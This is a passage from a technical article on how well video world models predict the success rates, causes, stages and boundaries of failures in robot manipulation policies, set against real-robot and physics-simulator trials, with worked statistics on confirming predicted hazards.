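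The tester can't use the order of events to tell the two causes apart, because the doubtful part of the video is the failure itself. Some of the evidence may still be usable. If the commands close the gripper three centimetres to the side of the handle, the policy has probably missed, whatever the brush does in the video. If the fingers close squarely around the handle and it still slides out, the tester should hold the video back from robot testing, unless a dropped object in that scene would be dangerous enough to justify a trial.

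## What trials on real robots have confirmed

Real trials can test a video world model in two ways. Testers can compare success rates to see whether policies or conditions rank in the same order in the model as on the robot. They can also take a single failure from a generated video and see whether the robot repeats it. Researchers have published thousands of real trials alongside such models, and nearly all of them compare success rates.

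### The Veo trials in ordinary scenes

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* reports more than 1,600 real-robot trials of eight versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device. The trials covered five tasks for the two-armed ALOHA 2 robot, including putting grapes into one compartment of a box and a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag.

For the ordinary scenes, the team prepared 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They moved the objects, changed the distractors and used robots with different backdrops. They also varied some instructions by rewording them, adding spelling mistakes ("brwn bar"), translating them into Spanish or making them more specific. Each policy started from the same images on the robot and in Veo (Robotics). One real run per policy and combination would come to 640 trials and leave about 1,000 for the altered scenes and the safety tests, but the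 paper does not give the split.

The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, but they rose roughly in line with them and ranked the eight policies in nearly the right order. The individual rates appear only as points in a chart.

All eight policies belong to one family, and the tasks resemble the data that trained both the policies and the video model. The result therefore supports using Veo (Robotics) to choose between versions of a policy on familiar tasks. It is much weaker evidence for using the model on the unusual scenes that a search for failures would produce.

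### Measuring errors in a ranking

The study measures ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $\hat{R}_i$ its predicted rate. For $n$ policies,

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[(\hat{R}_i < \hat{R}_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\right]$$

The last factor is 1 if the prediction puts the two policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Each policy contributes its worst misordering, weighted by how far apart the two policies really are. Take three policies with these success rates:

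| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Y | 60% | 20% | 0.10 |
| Z | 50% | 30% | 0.10 |

The prediction swaps Y and Z, whose real rates differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is $(0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3 \approx 0.07$. If the prediction had reversed the whole order, the MMRV would have been 0.27.

MMRV takes into account only the order of the predicted success rates, not how high they are. Predictions of 8%, 6% and 5% for these policies would score a perfect 0, even though the world model would show failures in at least 92% of runs. A tester can therefore learn little from a low MMRV about whether a particular failure is real.

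### Altered scenes rebuilt on a real table

The team rebuilt the edited scenes on a real table as closely as they could and ran five of the eight policies in them.

The most detailed result concerns Policy A, the strongest policy in ordinary scenes. Veo (Robotics) predicted that small and large distractors would hurt its performance least, a new background more, and a new object to handle most. Compared with the real trials, these predictions had an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. Because the MMRV is not zero, the predictions must have tied or misordered at least one pair of conditions. With four conditions, swapping one pair would give an MMRV of 0.06 if their real success rates differed by 12 points.

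The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If it covers only the four kinds of change, a value at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 14% of the time, assuming the rates are normally distributed. The ranking would still have been useful in practice, since a developer who followed it would have collected more data with unfamiliar objects, where the real robot also had trouble.

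Across the five policies, Choromanski and colleagues found a strong correlation between predicted and real success rates for backgrounds and distractors. The comparison was less informative for new objects because all five policies did badly, so their success rates differed little. A high confirmation rate with new objects would likewise reflect the policies' poor performance more than the simulator's accuracy.

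In the generated videos, Policy A reached for familiar objects instead of new ones. The real trials confirm that the policy does badly with new objects, but the paper does not report how often the real robot made this mistake, so the trials do not confirm that it is the reason.

### Two hazards staged with props

The safety tests come closest to confirming individual failures. The team used props to recreate the scenes for two of the unsafe behaviours described earlier, touching a person's hand while fetching a red block and closing a laptop on scissors. The real robot showed both behaviours.

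These trials show that the two weaknesses are real, which a simulator alone could not have established. But Choromanski and colleagues do not report how many predicted hazards they tried, how many times they ran each one, or whether any failed to reproduce, so nobody can compute a confirmation rate. They point to further examples of unsafe behaviour on the project website, but examples alone do not show how many hazards they tried. They also do not report running scenes that the simulator had shown as safe, so nobody can estimate how many hazards it misses.

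Even a favourable reading would leave the confirmation rate very uncertain. Suppose the team had drawn two predicted hazards at random, tried each once and reproduced both. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the share of predicted hazards that reproduce is the value $p$ at which two out of two would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p^2 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.22$$

If the team tried only two hazards and reproduced both, the lower bound on the simulator's reproduction rate is 22% at one-sided 95% confidence, so more than three quarters of its predicted hazards could still be false. If the team tried more than two and published only the ones that worked, 22% is too high. To raise the bound to 95%, a team would need to reproduce 59 hazards in 59 attempts.

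Video models also handle these two kinds of hazard relatively well. Whether the gripper touches the hand depends mostly on the arm's path, and the laptop hazard depends on whether the policy moves the scissors first. Neither danger depends on friction or grip force. A glass slipping from the gripper's fingers would be a harder test, but the paper describes no such trial.

Props also limit what the trials can show. A person may pull their hand away or reach further in, and a policy may respond differently to an artificial hand than to a real one. Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that tests with props are not fully representative and recommend combining large-scale simulation with careful small-scale trials.

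### Predictions from a first image

Majumdar and colleagues ran a more complete set of real-robot trials to test RoboART, which predicts success from edited photographs without generating video. They ran each of their two policies at least 20 times under each of the twelve changes, for more than 500 trials in total. The rank correlation between predicted and real success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other.

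RoboART predicted that a change in table height would affect a policy much more than a person standing close to the table, and trials on real robots confirmed this. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

The team says its average errors of 10 and 19 percentage points are roughly what noise in 20 trials would produce. Noise could explain the 10-point error, but most of the 19-point error must come from something else. With 20 trials, a measured success rate is off by about 9 points on average in the worst case, when the true rate is 50%, and noise in the 100 edited images adds little to this.

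The predictions did not improve when Majumdar and colleagues repeated them with real images from the start of the trials, which removes any error from the image editor. The average errors were then 20 and 21 points. They note that these predictions are noisier because they used only about 20 images per condition. Still, there is no sign that better edits would fix the method. The problem may be the assumption that an unfamiliar image leads to failure.

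The team then used the predictions to choose new training data. They recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance (blue light, a blue background and the changed table height) and retrained one policy. On the robot, its success rate rose by a factor of two to seven in those conditions, and by a factor of two to five under other colours of light and background, for which the team had collected no new demonstrations. This wider improvement makes the value of the predictions harder to judge, because demonstrations under red light, for example, might have worked nearly as well. The experiment has no comparison policy retrained on the same amount of data from other conditions.

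### A hazard that the video did not show

For *WorldEval*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 real trials on a two-armed robot, with four policies and five tasks, such as clearing a table and handing over a block. Their world model takes its input from inside the policy's network, using the numbers the network is about to turn into actions instead of motor commands.

On three of the tasks, the model's success rates had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real ones and an average MMRV of 0.04. A physics simulator with the same type of robot had a correlation of 0.41 and an MMRV of 0.26. Each task was used to compare only a handful of policies, and their large differences in quality make them easier to rank. Li and colleagues say they aim to rank policies correctly, not to replicate each real run.

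Li and colleagues also present the system as a detector of unsafe policies, based on one example in which a policy unexpectedly raised both of the robot's arms straight up. The generated video broke down into a mosaic of coloured blocks instead of showing the raised arms. They suggest that the policy's internal numbers were badly learned, so the video model could not produce a coherent video from them.

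A broken video can be a useful warning that something is unfamiliar, much like RoboART's anomaly score, but it does not identify a hazard. A harmless but unusual movement might also break the video, and the single example is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate. Checking for broken videos would probably also miss the dangers that the Veo tests looked for. For example, closing a laptop is an ordinary movement, so the video should be clear whether or not there are scissors on the keyboard.

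### Comparisons with existing robot scores

Several later studies reduce the need for new trials by using existing results. Jeon and colleagues compared *RoboWorld* with RoboArena, a benchmark in which several laboratories score policies on the same type of robot arm. They started each generated rollout from the first images of a real RoboArena episode. Across eight policies, the average RoboWorld scores correlated at 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard.

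The correlation depends on the judge and how it scores the videos. With plain success rates instead of scores from 0 to 5, it fell to 0.901. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o as the judge, the correlation was 0.944 with scores and 0.876 with success rates. These correlations are all high, but they describe averages over hundreds of rollouts per policy, not which episodes fail.

In the same paper, Jeon and colleagues applied the method to places where it would be hard to run a robot. They edited real starting images into eight settings, including a spacecraft, a nuclear facility and a mine tunnel, and kept 746 scenes after checking them by hand. The policies' scores in these scenes correlated at 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, which they take as a sign that the method could support safe evaluation before deployment.

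But the leaderboard is based on tests in ordinary rooms, and no robot worked in a mine or a spacecraft. The correlation shows that the policies kept nearly the same order when the background changed. A world model that left out everything special about a mine, such as dust or uneven ground, would produce the same result. A simulator that revealed a policy's mine-specific weakness would lower the correlation.

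*WoVR+* (2026) has a better design for checking individual failures because it started each generated run from the first images of a corresponding real run. It tested two policies on three tasks, with 120 real runs and 120 generated runs for each of the six combinations. Across these combinations, real and generated success rates had a correlation of 0.97 and a rank correlation of 0.94. With six items and no ties, that rank correlation means the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent combinations. Comparing the runs within each of the 720 pairs could also give counts of confirmed, invented and missed failures, which success rates don't show.

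The benchmark behind *GigaWorld-1* contains 2,989 real trajectories for eight tasks, about half of them recorded while policies controlled the robot. Ma and colleagues compare closed-loop rollouts with these recordings on the four-point scale described earlier. The 324,000 simulated rollouts they report are short segments, and a full episode takes 20 to 30 of them. The total is therefore roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes, still far more than in the other studies. A rollout that shows failure where the real robot succeeded gets the same score as one that shows success where the robot failed, so average scores don't distinguish these errors.

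A claim that a world model agrees with real robots may involve little new hardware testing. In *WorldGym*, Yang reports that success rates in the world model correlate highly with those on real robots. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which reuses the test, the real-robot rates for its 17 tabletop tasks come from results that Kim and colleagues had already published. This is a sensible way to compare policies, but it cannot confirm a failure that the world model found, because the real runs came first and the two sets are not matched run by run.

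### Why some models show too many failures and others too few

The Veo rollouts made the policies look worse than they were, but *BridgeV2W* tends to overestimate success compared with real robots. In the replay tests described earlier, some models also showed failing actions as successes.

The first version of *WorldGym* made both errors, as mentioned earlier. Quevedo and colleagues measured them against the LIBERO physics simulator, so the figures are not hardware results. They ran the policy OpenVLA on four groups of tasks, and then ran it again with random noise added to its actions:

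| Test | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| Object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| Goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| Long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| All tasks, noise 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| All tasks, noise 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| All tasks, noise 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

The standard errors reach 22 points, but the model's estimates were too low for the original policy on every group of tasks and too high for every noisy version. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the model is more likely to hallucinate success when the actions are unfamiliar. For the real robot, they only replayed recorded actions and moved the gripper in one direction at a time, then compared the videos by eye. In the generated videos, the arm followed the commands well, but objects sometimes vanished or changed.

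Part of the conflict between pessimistic and optimistic results may be simple arithmetic. With $f$ again for the real failure rate, $m$ for the share of real failures missed and $r$ for the share of real successes shown correctly, the predicted success rate minus the real one is

$$f\,m - (1-f)(1-r)$$

The first term counts failures the model misses, and the second counts successes it wrongly shows as failures. When a policy rarely fails, there are few failures to miss and many successes to get wrong. With $m = 0.3$ and $r = 0.8$, a policy that really succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed 75% of the time, and one that really succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed 35% of the time. The same simulator therefore underestimates the strong policy and overestimates the weak one. A benchmark that replays only failing actions sets $f = 1$, so it can detect overestimates of success but never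 underestimates.

The model in *Inertial Video World Models* overrated only the weakest of four policies, which fits this well. Setting $m = 0.14$ and $r = 0.75$ reproduces all four of the paper's published rates to within about five points. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports a similar pattern, again measured against LIBERO. Its comparison model, a fine-tuned version of the video model Wan 2.2, underrated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 points, while the paper's own model stayed within 7 points for all eight.

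The arithmetic explains only part of the *WorldGym* table. On long tasks, the model showed 16% success for the original policy and 50% for the slightly noisy one, although the original policy was much better in reality. Fixed values of $m$ and $r$ could reverse the order only if the model showed success more often for real failures than for real successes. Measurement noise could account for some of the reversal. Otherwise, the error rates must change with the task and the actions, as Quevedo and colleagues suggest.

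Researchers have offered other explanations for particular systems. *BridgeV2W* attributes its model's optimism to training data made up mostly of expert demonstrations, which teach the model to repair small errors. A lenient judge, like the one in *RoboWorld*, raises scores even when the video is right. Scoring only success or failure can lower them, because an object that vanishes from the video then counts against the policy. Jeon and colleagues avoid this with a scale that gives partial credit for what the policy achieved before the fault.

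No published explanation exists for why Veo (Robotics) predicts success rates that are too low. Choromanski and colleagues refer readers to the paper's discussion section, but that section does not address the gap. The scoring problem that Jeon and colleagues describe is a plausible cause, because the Veo raters also had only two labels and the model had trouble with small objects. The eight-second limit could also matter if the real robot had longer to finish, and a policy may perform worse on generated images than on real ones. All three explanations are conjecture. Image editing can't be the main cause, because predicted success was also too low in ordinary scenes that started from real photographs.

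A tester could separate these causes with little extra work. Raters could mark which existing videos show a fault before the failure. If the gap disappears when those videos are excluded, the scoring was responsible. Replaying the commands from successful real runs in the video model would rule out the policy's reaction to generated images, so any remaining failures would come from the video model or the raters.

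### What a gap in success rates reveals about failures

A pessimistic gap, whatever its cause, limits how many of the apparent failures can be real. In matched runs, the number of invented failures minus the number of missed ones equals the number of real successes minus the number of predicted ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70 of 100 scenes on the robot and in 50 of the same scenes in the world model. At least 20 of the model's 50 failures must be invented, plus one more for each real failure the model missed.

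*PrimeSim* evaluates its comparison model against LIBERO, which stands in for reality. From the same 300 starting states, the strongest of eight policies succeeded in 85.0% of runs in LIBERO and 66.7% in the world model. It failed 45 times in LIBERO and 100 times in the world model, so at least 55 of the world-model failures had no counterpart in LIBERO. Across all eight policies, success rates in the world model still had a correlation of 0.91 with those in LIBERO. That might be good enough for choosing between policies, but most of the failures the world model produced for the best policy were false.

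Choromanski and colleagues could make the same calculation for each of the eight Veo policies in the ordinary scenes, where the runs are paired. They could get the minimum number of invented failures from the charted rates, and the actual number from the scores for the individual pairs.

The direction of the gap between predicted and real success also helps show how many failures the search misses. Veo (Robotics) also underestimated Policy A's success rate in the altered scenes. If that held even for new objects, where the policies failed most of the time, Veo can't have turned many real failures into successes, because those would have raised the predicted rate. It would then produce many false alarms but miss few real failures, which would suit a safety search better than the reverse, provided the tester can run the extra trials.

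### What a faithful repeat has to match

When a tester tries to reproduce a world-model failure on the real robot, any difference in the result should come from the simulator, not from the tester's setup. Both trials must therefore use the same policy version and the same instruction, down to the spelling, and the policy should carry out the same number of commands before each new query. Timing is harder to match, because a video model can pause while the policy computes, but a real robot keeps moving. Gemini Robotics On-Device, for example, computes its next chunk of commands while the robot is still carrying out the previous one.

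The real starting scene has to match the one in the video in the position and size of every object, the lighting, the cameras and the pose of the arms. *WoVR+* achieves this with almost no extra work by photographing the real scene first and generating video from the photographs. A search for hazards starts from edited images instead, to avoid staging every scene. To confirm a failure, the tester then has to recreate the edited image by hand, and misplacing a cup by three centimetres may be enough to change a grasp.

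To check whether this matters, the tester can photograph the real scene with all the robot's cameras once it is ready, then run the world model again from those photographs. If the failure disappears from the video, the edited image or the rebuilding probably caused it. If the failure stays in the video over several runs but does not happen on the robot, the error is in the video model or the judge.

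The real run should last as long as the generated one and be judged by the same rule for success. Otherwise, the robot may have time to correct a mistake after the point where the video ended. The real run must also be closed-loop, not a replay of the recorded commands. The people who score the real runs should not know which scenes the simulator marked as failures.

### What one failed repeat means

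If the tester does all this and the robot succeeds, the failure may still be real, because policies and real scenes vary from run to run. A failure that occurs in 60% of trials will be absent from a single trial 40% of the time. Suppose the tester initially thought the failure was equally likely to be real or invented by the video model, and that an invented failure would still happen by chance in 5% of trials. One success then lowers the probability that the failure is real from 50% to about 30%, and three successes in a row lower it to about 7%.

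The next table gives one-sided 95% bounds on the true rate of the failure in one scene, based on repeated runs of that scene. The calculation is the same as for the two staged hazards.

| Real runs | If all of them fail, the true rate is at least | If none of them fails, the true rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |

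Ten runs without a failure are probably enough to stop testing for a dropped sponge, but not for contact with a person's hand, because the robot might still touch the hand in one run out of four. Even after 20 runs without contact, the true rate could be as high as 14%, whereas a single contact with a dummy hand proves that the policy can cause one. A tester who sees one contact in 20 runs should therefore treat the hazard as confirmed, even if the world model showed it happening every time.

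## Whether the simulator gets the cause, stage and conditions of failure right

A confirmed failure can still lead a developer to the wrong repair. Suppose a generated video shows a robot trying to pick up the laundry basket when it should pick up a cloth, and the real robot then picks up the cloth and drops it. The video suggests that the policy chose the wrong target, but the real run suggests that it needs more training in holding cloth. Users also can't set operating limits from a success rate averaged over many basket positions, because the average doesn't show how far the basket can move before the policy starts to fail.

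The best recent results are for success rates. The world model in *PrimeSim* ranked eight policies in the same order as the LIBERO simulator, with an average gap of 2.8 percentage points. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, predicted and real success rates for six policies had a correlation of 0.983 over 90 matched sessions. *DreamDojo* (2026), which introduced the world model of that name, reports a correlation of 0.995 between success rates in the model and those of a real robot packing fruit in 20 scenes. It also reports that success rates in the model are often too high, and links this to difficulty in generating "nuanced failures".

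### Paired runs with labelled failures

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang et al., October 2026) tests whether world models reproduce the failures behind such rates. It pairs each closed-loop rollout in a world model with a reference run in a physics simulator or on a real robot, using the same policy and starting conditions.

| Platform | Tasks | Policies per task | Reference runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots | 20 | 5 | 5,000 |
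| LIBERO, a simulator of a one-armed robot | 10 | 3 | 1,500 |
| G1, a real humanoid robot | 2 | 4 | 400 |

The team tested seven world models on RoboTwin and six of them on the other two platforms. Before testing a model on a platform, the team fine-tuned it for 60,000 steps on expert data from that platform. The models had therefore seen the robot and the tasks, but probably few failures.

Two experts labelled the cause and stage of every failure and agreed 92% of the time, and a third settled their disagreements. Generated rollouts could run up to 20% longer than their reference runs. To check that this limit wasn't creating failures, the team extended 3,500 failed rollouts, and only 17 succeeded.

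Policies don't behave identically every time, so the team ran each policy a second time in the two physics simulators and compared the two sets of reference runs. This baseline shows how closely a perfect simulator could be expected to match the reference runs. The G1 has no such baseline.

### Planning failures and execution failures

The cause test sorts failures into two types. In a planning failure, the robot picks the wrong target or does the steps in the wrong order, for example by trying to put soap in a drawer it hasn't opened. In an execution failure, it attempts the right step but fails to complete it, for example by closing the gripper beside a mug's handle.

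Let $p_c^{\text{ref}}$ be the share of all reference runs that end in a failure of type $c$, and $p_c^{\text{wm}}$ the share in the world model. The type frequency error is the average difference over the two types:

$$\mathrm{TFE} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \left| p_c^{\text{ref}} - p_c^{\text{wm}} \right|$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 40% of reference runs, with 10% planning failures and 50% execution failures. In the world model, it also succeeds in 40% of runs, but with 40% planning failures and 20% execution failures. The success rates match exactly, but the type frequency error is 30 points.

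On RoboTwin, the seven models had average errors of 15.9 to 33.5 points, compared with 6.1 for repeated reference runs. On LIBERO, the errors were 27.1 to 38.1 points, against 4.5.

Some of this error comes from getting the overall failure rate wrong rather than from confusing the two causes. If a policy has execution failures in 20% of reference runs and 60% of world-model runs, the error is 20 points even though every failure has the right cause. A success rate that is off by 30 points produces an error of at least 15 points, as long as the experts can classify every failure.

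A second measure shows whether policies with more failures of a given type in the reference runs also have more of them in the world model. It is the correlation across policies, calculated for each failure type and then averaged. The best RoboTwin model, DW05, reached 0.402, compared with 0.814 for repeated reference runs. Another model, A2World, had a correlation of 0.353 for planning failures and −0.086 for execution failures. A2World could therefore help a developer somewhat in finding the policy that most often picks the wrong object, but not in finding the one that grasps objects worst.

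The labels describe visible behaviour, and the team says they don't establish what went wrong inside the policy. In a generated video, the policy may not be at fault, because a vanishing object can make a run look like a planning failure.

### The stage at which a task breaks down

For the stage test, the team divided each task into steps such as reaching, grasping and placing. The experts then marked the earliest event that prevented the robot from finishing. The stage frequency error adds up the differences over all stages $s$:

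$$\mathrm{SFE} = \sum_{s} \left| p_s^{\text{ref}} - p_s^{\text{wm}} \right|$$

It runs from 0 to 2, because it is a sum rather than an average. The matching correlation is

$$\mathrm{SPC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{corr}\left(\mathbf{p}_s^{\text{ref}}, \mathbf{p}_s^{\text{wm}}\right)$$

where each list $\mathbf{p}_s$ holds one failure frequency per policy, and $\mathcal{S}$ contains the stages for which a correlation can be calculated.

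The correlations on RoboTwin ranged from −0.123 to 0.095, compared with 0.903 for repeated reference runs. The world models therefore gave practically no information about which policies tend to fail at which stage. Their stage frequency errors ranged from 0.633 to 0.817, compared with 0.094 for the repeated reference runs.

In one RoboTwin task that illustrates these errors, the robot has to arrange three blocks by size, starting with the smallest. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a policy called FastWAM failed at each stage, in the physics simulator and in three of the world models.

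| Stage | Physics simulator | DW05 | DreamDojo | BWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Grasp the small block | 66 | 20 | 6 | 66 |
| Move it to the right | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Place | 16 | 24 | 46 | 10 |
| Grasp the medium block | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Move it to the centre | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grasp the large block | 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Move it to the left | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All stages | 88 | 86 | 76 | 100 |

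DW05 has almost the right total number of failures, but it shows less than a third of the failures at the first grasp. DreamDojo moves the main problem from grasping to placing for all five policies. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would collect demonstrations of placing blocks, even though the policy mostly can't pick up the small one. BWM gets the main problem right for this policy, although it shows no successes.

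DreamDojo may be wrong about only one step, the first grasp. In the physics simulator, 98% of runs reach the first grasp, and about two thirds of those fail there. Half of the remaining runs then fail at placement. In DreamDojo, only 7% of the runs that reach the first grasp fail there, and 56% of the remaining runs fail at placement, which is close to the simulator's rate. Placement looks like the main problem in DreamDojo because many runs that should have failed at the grasp get past it. These figures are approximate because the benchmark uses one "reach" label and one "place" label for all three blocks. Still, a tester can find the step that the world model gets wrong by calculating each stage's failure rate among only the runs that reach it.

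The same model makes the opposite error on LIBERO. In a task that begins with picking up a can of soup, three policies fail at that grasp in 18%, 36% and 26% of reference runs, but in 98% to 100% of DreamDojo's rollouts. The model gets the stage of failure right but greatly overstates how often the failure occurs.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement on success rates doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. Their evidence supports this, but it comes mainly from one model, DW05, which had a success-rate correlation of 0.597 and a stage correlation of 0.052. Most of the models did poorly on both measures. The next best success-rate correlation was 0.260, while repeated reference runs reached 0.942. DreamDojo's success-rate correlation was −0.307, compared with 0.995 in its own paper. The test in that paper was much easier because it compared checkpoints of one policy on one task, and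 the world model was fine-tuned on the same data as the policy. Nobody has yet run the stage test on a model that predicts success rates as well as the one in *PrimeSim*, and such a model might also be better at locating failures.

### The conditions under which a policy starts to fail

The third test looks for failure boundaries, where a small change in the scene turns success into failure. The team moved, rotated or resized one object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step in the physics simulator. It kept pairs of neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, until it had 60 pairs for each simulator. It then did ten new reference runs at both ends of every pair and used only those for the comparison, so that chance results in the first runs would not exaggerate the changes.

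Each world model also ran the policy ten times at both ends. For a pair of conditions $x_i$ and $x_j$ with success rates $S(x_i)$ and $S(x_j)$, the change is $\Delta = S(x_i) - S(x_j)$. Over a set $\mathcal{B}$ of pairs, the two measures are

$$\mathrm{OA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{\mathcal{B}} \mathbb{1}\left[\Delta_{\text{ref}}\,\Delta_{\text{wm}} > 0\right]$$

$$\mathrm{GE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{\mathcal{B}} \left|\Delta_{\text{ref}} - \Delta_{\text{wm}}\right|$$

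Order accuracy (OA) is the share of pairs for which the world model gets the direction of the change right. Gap error (GE) is how far off the model is on the size of the change.

In one RoboTwin task, the policy LingBot-VLA-v2 has to adjust a bottle. When the bottle's rotation changes from −60° to −80°, success in the physics simulator falls from 100% to 0%. Four world models show success rising and one shows no change. Only A2World and GE-Sim 2.0 show it falling, each by 20 points instead of 100, a gap error of 80 points. With ten runs at each rotation, 20 points is a difference of two runs, so even these two results could be chance.

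Across 60 RoboTwin pairs, the seven models understated the real change in success in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). That percentage makes the models look slightly worse than they are, because the team chose the pairs for their large changes and no model can overstate a real fall of 100 points. The comparisons also share pairs, so they aren't 420 independent results.

The direction of the change is a fairer test, but the results are still poor. The best order accuracy was 68.5% for changes in position, 59.0% for rotation and 75.8% for size, compared with 95% to 100% for repeated reference runs. With ten runs at each end, a world model that ignored the change and showed 50% success at both ends would get the direction right 41% of the time by chance. Six of the seven models scored at or below that level for rotation.

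A simulator's accuracy on one kind of change is weak evidence of its accuracy on others. Ctrl-World had the best order accuracy for size, at 75.8%, but only 35.9% for rotation. GE-Sim 2.0 was best for rotation but scored only 42.4% for size.

On LIBERO, order accuracy was never above 17.5%, partly because some models showed failure everywhere. When the team rotated a book from 40° to 50°, the success rate of a policy that puts it in a desk caddy fell from 100% to 70%. DreamDojo, DW05 and GE-Sim 2.0 all showed 0% at both angles. These predictions are too pessimistic and, like predictions of constant success, give no sign of the drop between the two angles.

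### What changes on the real humanoid

The G1 runs used a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands. Its tasks were to sweep rubbish into a dustpan and to put clothes in a basket. Four versions of a policy called Kairos attempted each task 50 times, with success rates from 28% to 78%. The next table compares the errors on the three platforms. Cause errors are in percentage points, and stage errors run from 0 to 2.

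| World model | Cause, RoboTwin | Cause, LIBERO | Cause, G1 | Stage, RoboTwin | Stage, LIBERO | Stage, G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2World | 21.1 | 27.1 | 9.3 | 0.783 | 0.791 | 0.337 |
| BWM | 23.6 | – | – | 0.751 | – | – |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 33.5 | 28.8 | 23.6 | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.834 |
| Ctrl-World | 17.1 | 27.6 | 10.8 | 0.633 | 0.739 | 0.616 |
| DW05 | 15.9 | 31.0 | 18.0 | 0.655 | 0.907 | 0.685 |
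| DreamDojo | 22.4 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 0.667 | 0.991 | 0.707 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 18.4 | 34.2 | 9.2 | 0.721 | 0.879 | 0.473 |
| Repeated reference runs | 6.1 | 4.5 | – | 0.094 | 0.109 | – |

Five of the six models had smaller cause errors on the real robot than on RoboTwin. The best of them, GE-Sim 2.0 and A2World, were off by about 9 points, which may be close to the limit of what 50 runs can measure. If a type of failure occurs in a quarter of all runs, its measured rate will differ by about 7 points on average between two independent sets of 50 runs.

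Stage errors are less encouraging. They fell sharply for A2World and GE-Sim 2.0 but hardly changed for the other four, even though the G1 tasks offer fewer chances to place a failure in the wrong stage. Both have only four stages, while some RoboTwin tasks have twelve.

It is unclear why some models do better on the G1. Video models learn mostly from real footage, so real camera images may suit them better than rendered ones. The two tasks may also be easier to predict.

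Some of the G1 correlations are higher than those on RoboTwin, but they vary widely between tasks. A2World had the best stage correlation for sweeping (0.467) and the worst for clothes (0.055). DreamDojo had the best stage correlation for clothes (0.482), but its cause correlation for sweeping was −0.500. Assuming normally distributed rates, a single correlation across only four policies would be at least 0.5 away from zero half the time by chance. Averaging over stages reduces this noise, but not enough to choose a world model from these numbers.

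In earlier work with real robots, Ma and colleagues split four tasks into steps, such as opening a takeaway box and pouring out the fries, and compared the generated and real success rates at each step. Two of the three models they compared with *GigaWorld-1* tended to show too much success, while *GigaWorld-1* was more balanced. The comparison covers how often the robot completes each step, but not what kind of mistake it makes when it fails.

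Zhang and colleagues ran the boundary test only in the physics simulators RoboTwin and LIBERO, not on real robots, so its results show how well the world models agree with those simulators. On a real robot, the bottle might become hard to grasp at a different angle, or success might decline more gradually.

### How flat predictions hide failures from a search

The error rates used earlier explain why a world model can flatten a boundary. With $r$ and $m$ again as the shares of real successes and real failures that the model shows as successes, a real success rate of $S$ appears as $\hat{S} = rS + m(1-S)$. If $r$ and $m$ are the same at both ends of a boundary, the change the model shows is

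$$\hat{S}_1 - \hat{S}_2 = (r-m)(S_1 - S_2)$$

A model with $r = 0.9$ and $m = 0.6$ shows 30% of any real change in success rate, so a real fall from 100% to 0% appears as a fall from 90% to 60%. When optimism bias raises $m$ towards $r$, the model shows success on both sides of the boundary. In the book example, $r$ and $m$ are both close to zero, so the model shows failure on both sides.

This matters for a search because testers often most want to find the scenes just past a boundary, which look ordinary and differ only slightly from scenes where the policy works. If the world model shows the bottle task succeeding equally often at −60° and −80°, a sweep over angles will record −80° as safe, and an optimiser that uses success rates to choose its next scene gets no signal to move toward −80°. If the model shows failure everywhere, the search returns both angles, and the tester can't tell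 which one to try on the real robot.

More rollouts help a tester detect a change in success rate between two scenes only if the world model reproduces at least part of that change. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% success from 40% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 95 rollouts of each scene.

Before searching for failures, a tester can check the world model against a change already known to lower the real robot's success rate, such as the change in table height in the RoboART trials. Rollouts started from real photographs at both heights would show how much of that drop the model reproduces.

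Even if the world model reproduces little, the tester can use it to suggest which objects to vary, and then find the limit on the robot. A few positions can be enough. If the policy works at one end of an 80-centimetre range and fails at the other, with a single boundary between them, repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range locates the boundary to within 4 centimetres after five positions. Each position needs several runs, because a policy near its limit will sometimes succeed.

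## Correcting the simulator with failures that were actually executed

Hardware trials produce recordings of what each action sequence actually led to, including failures that the world model showed as successes. Developers can fine-tune the world model on these recordings before the next search. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues published CureWM, a method for doing this, and tested which recordings help most.

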